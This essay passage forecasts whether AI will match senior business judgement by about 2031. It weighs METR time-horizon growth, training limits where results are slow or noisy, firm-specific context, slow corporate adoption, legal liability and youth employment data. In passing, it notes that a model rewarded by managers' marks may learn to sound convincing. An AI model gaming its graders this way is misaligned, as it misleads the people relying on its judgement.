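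Horizons have grown faster than METR's own staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made in January, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Cotra's central guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

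At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, by mid-2028. By late 2031, it would be about 100,000 times longer than now, or roughly 2,000 years of one person's work. That last figure has no clear meaning, because nobody can time a person on such a task. Either the trend will slow or the measure will stop being useful well before then.

The measurements are already becoming less precise. METR has few very long tasks, and it often estimates how long they would take a person instead of timing people, as it did for shorter tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three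 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

The method does not fit the Remote Labor Index, because it works only if longer tasks are harder, and on these freelance projects they are not. In the formula, *k* would be close to zero. If an agent completes 15.8% of projects whatever their length, it has no 50% horizon, because there is no length at which it completes half. The Center for AI Safety therefore still reports the share of acceptable projects.

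Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In February, Epoch AI noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for coding, but that both were doubling roughly twice a year. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so at that rate computer use would be a little over three years behind coding. If business judgement lagged by a similar amount, it could still catch up by 2031. But nobody has measured a horizon for business judgement, and it may not have one.

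In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon on benchmarks would handle tasks of about 18 minutes inside the company.

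A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, so it might mean a delay. Naam argues that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But four months is a short period, and employees may give AI messier work as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. These are still some of the most relevant figures available, because they come from companies that use AI more than almost anyone and have a strong incentive to make it work.

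METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the study of AI-written research papers, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

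### Training works best with a clear score

The main doubt about AI's future ability concerns how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. A program can score thousands of coding attempts in the time a company takes to discuss one price rise. Newsroom America, summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. Ho makes the same argument about writing.

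Business results are slow and noisy. Suppose a better pricing policy adds 2% to a firm's yearly profit, but profit varies by about 10% from year to year for other reasons. Even if the firm knew what its average profit would have been under the old policy, it would need about 200 years of results to detect the improvement reliably. Chief executives have the same problem, which is one reason they learn less from experience than they think.

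The best reply is that an AI developer can learn from many firms at once. Two hundred similar firms would provide the 200 years of results in one year, if each firm's luck were independent of the others'. Developers can also train models in simulated businesses, or reward them based on marks from experienced managers. But a model trained in a simulation can learn only what the designers thought to include, and a model trained on managers' marks may learn to sound convincing.

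Skills may also carry over from work with clear scores to work without them. Models have improved greatly on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, which is good evidence that progress doesn't require an automatic score. METR's tests and Epoch's staff tasks suggest that progress is slower when the work depends more on judgement. The five-year date depends heavily on how much slower. If judgement improves a third as fast as coding, it would advance as far in five years as coding does in 20 months, which is a very long way at the pace of 2025 and 2026.

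Money also affects what developers work on. Ho expects them to prioritise coding over writing, because the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000 and around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. The same reasoning favours business judgement, because companies pay senior managers a great deal and would pay well for a system that improved their decisions.

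AI may also speed up its own development. According to Newsroom America, a METR study from November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that were true across the industry and lasted, the next five years could bring as much progress as ten years at the earlier pace. Much of the gain would probably go, at least at first, to coding and experiments with clear scores, the part of research AI does best.

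### Learning a firm from the inside

Senior people know things about their company that are not in any training data, such as which customer exaggerates and which project the founder will never agree to stop. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn these things by working there. The scaffold can save notes, but the model has to find the right note and recognise that it applies. A junior employee would remember most of Ho's forty comments on one article when writing the next, whereas Claude would have none of them unless somebody had saved them.

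Ho says AI could not yet do the job partly because it lacked context, and expects to spend more time on the parts that are hard to put into a prompt. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues more broadly that people who predict the end of office work underestimate what other people's jobs involve. It also suggests that by speeding up production, AI could create more work in coordination and decision-making. For example, a marketing team that gets 50 campaign ideas a week instead of five has more ideas to choose from.

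This objection is strongest against present systems. Ho expects future models to do much more of their learning after release, which would remove part of the obstacle. A lesson that an AI saves once is also available to every copy, an advantage no employee has. A new regional manager may need two years to learn how a company works, while a new copy of an agent could start with everything the other copies had written down.

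Long experience in one firm is also worth less in some areas than in others. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, ten years of watching customers respond to late deliveries can teach a manager a lot, but ten years of occasional acquisitions probably cannot. Lacking that experience would therefore hurt an AI little on acquisitions but more in daily dealings with people, where feedback is quick and much of what people learn is never written down.

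### Slow companies

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that change will be sudden, however good the models become. They call their view "AI as normal technology". Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise their buildings and working methods around it, and the two expect AI to spread through companies similarly. In a keynote speech published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself, and accepts that this could make the normal-technology view wrong.

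Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt is mainly about how quickly companies will adopt AI, so they could be right even if a model passed every test of judgement in 2029. A large bank would still have to connect the model to its old computer systems, decide who may overrule it, retrain staff and satisfy its regulators. If the bank had to take these steps one at a time and each took a year, it would finish in 2033.

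Supporters of the five-year date can reply that new firms have no old departments to reorganise, which is why BCG's imagined insurer takes customers from established companies. Demand for AI has also grown faster than forecasters expected. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was already earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. This revenue shows that companies are buying AI, but they may be using most of it for programming and research. People used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and getting its help with a task is very different from letting it make a decision.

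So far, the people who expected slow economic effects have a better forecasting record than those who expected slow technical progress. Slow adoption could also hold back AI's abilities. If companies don't let AI make decisions, developers won't have the results of those decisions to train on, and cautious boards won't have the long record of AI decisions they would want to see.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

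The law gives companies another reason to keep people in charge. Lukic and colleagues at BCG expect human founders to remain legally responsible even for AI-run firms. If a company loses money on a bad acquisition, it can dismiss the director who recommended it, and shareholders may be able to sue that director, neither of which is possible with a model.

But the law rarely requires the responsible person to have made every decision. Directors already answer for many decisions by employees they have never met, and banks answer for loan refusals made by software. A human owner could take responsibility for an AI's prices in the same way. The law does sometimes require a particular professional's own judgement, as when an auditor signs a company's accounts. Utah's prescribing pilots show that a government can relax even this requirement if the possible harm is small.

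Liability limits how much one person can delegate. A director with seven hours a day can spend about ten minutes on each of 40 decisions, but only about one minute on each of 400. A one-minute review is a formality, and few people would accept personal liability on that basis for decisions that could ruin the company. Directors would more probably let the AI set prices within a range and decide on acquisitions themselves.

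Like slow adoption, this is weak evidence of how well AI can judge. It could even start to favour AI. If a system had a clearly better record than human underwriters, an insurer that ignored its advice might have to explain why to its shareholders. That would take years of comparable results, which companies have barely begun to collect.

### What the employment figures show

If AI were already replacing professional judgement, one might expect employment to fall in the occupations most exposed to it. The clearest changes so far are among young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen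 more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

These results are compatible. If people under 26 make up 8% of an occupation, a 19% fall in their number reduces the total by only 1.5%, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in employment.

Statistics Canada was more sceptical. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), it found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy or higher interest rates could cause such a general fall. The timing in France also casts doubt on AI's role, because the models of late 2022 were too weak to replace many trainees. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected better models, and others because they had overhired during the pandemic.

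Even if AI caused the whole decline in employment among young workers, that would mainly be evidence about junior tasks. The decline fits the benchmark results in banking and law, where AI has improved fastest at work that firms give to analysts and trainees. Steady employment among senior staff fits the view that AI cannot yet replace their judgement, but it could also mean that AI can do so and companies have been slow to act. Firms usually stop recruiting before they dismiss experienced people, who cost more to remove and know the clients.

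The figures may matter more for the supply of senior professionals. Someone hired by a law firm in 2024 would have about seven years' experience by the end of 2031, and ten by 2034. If firms train fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced people to check AI's decisions in the 2030s, whether or not AI can work reliably without their checks by then.
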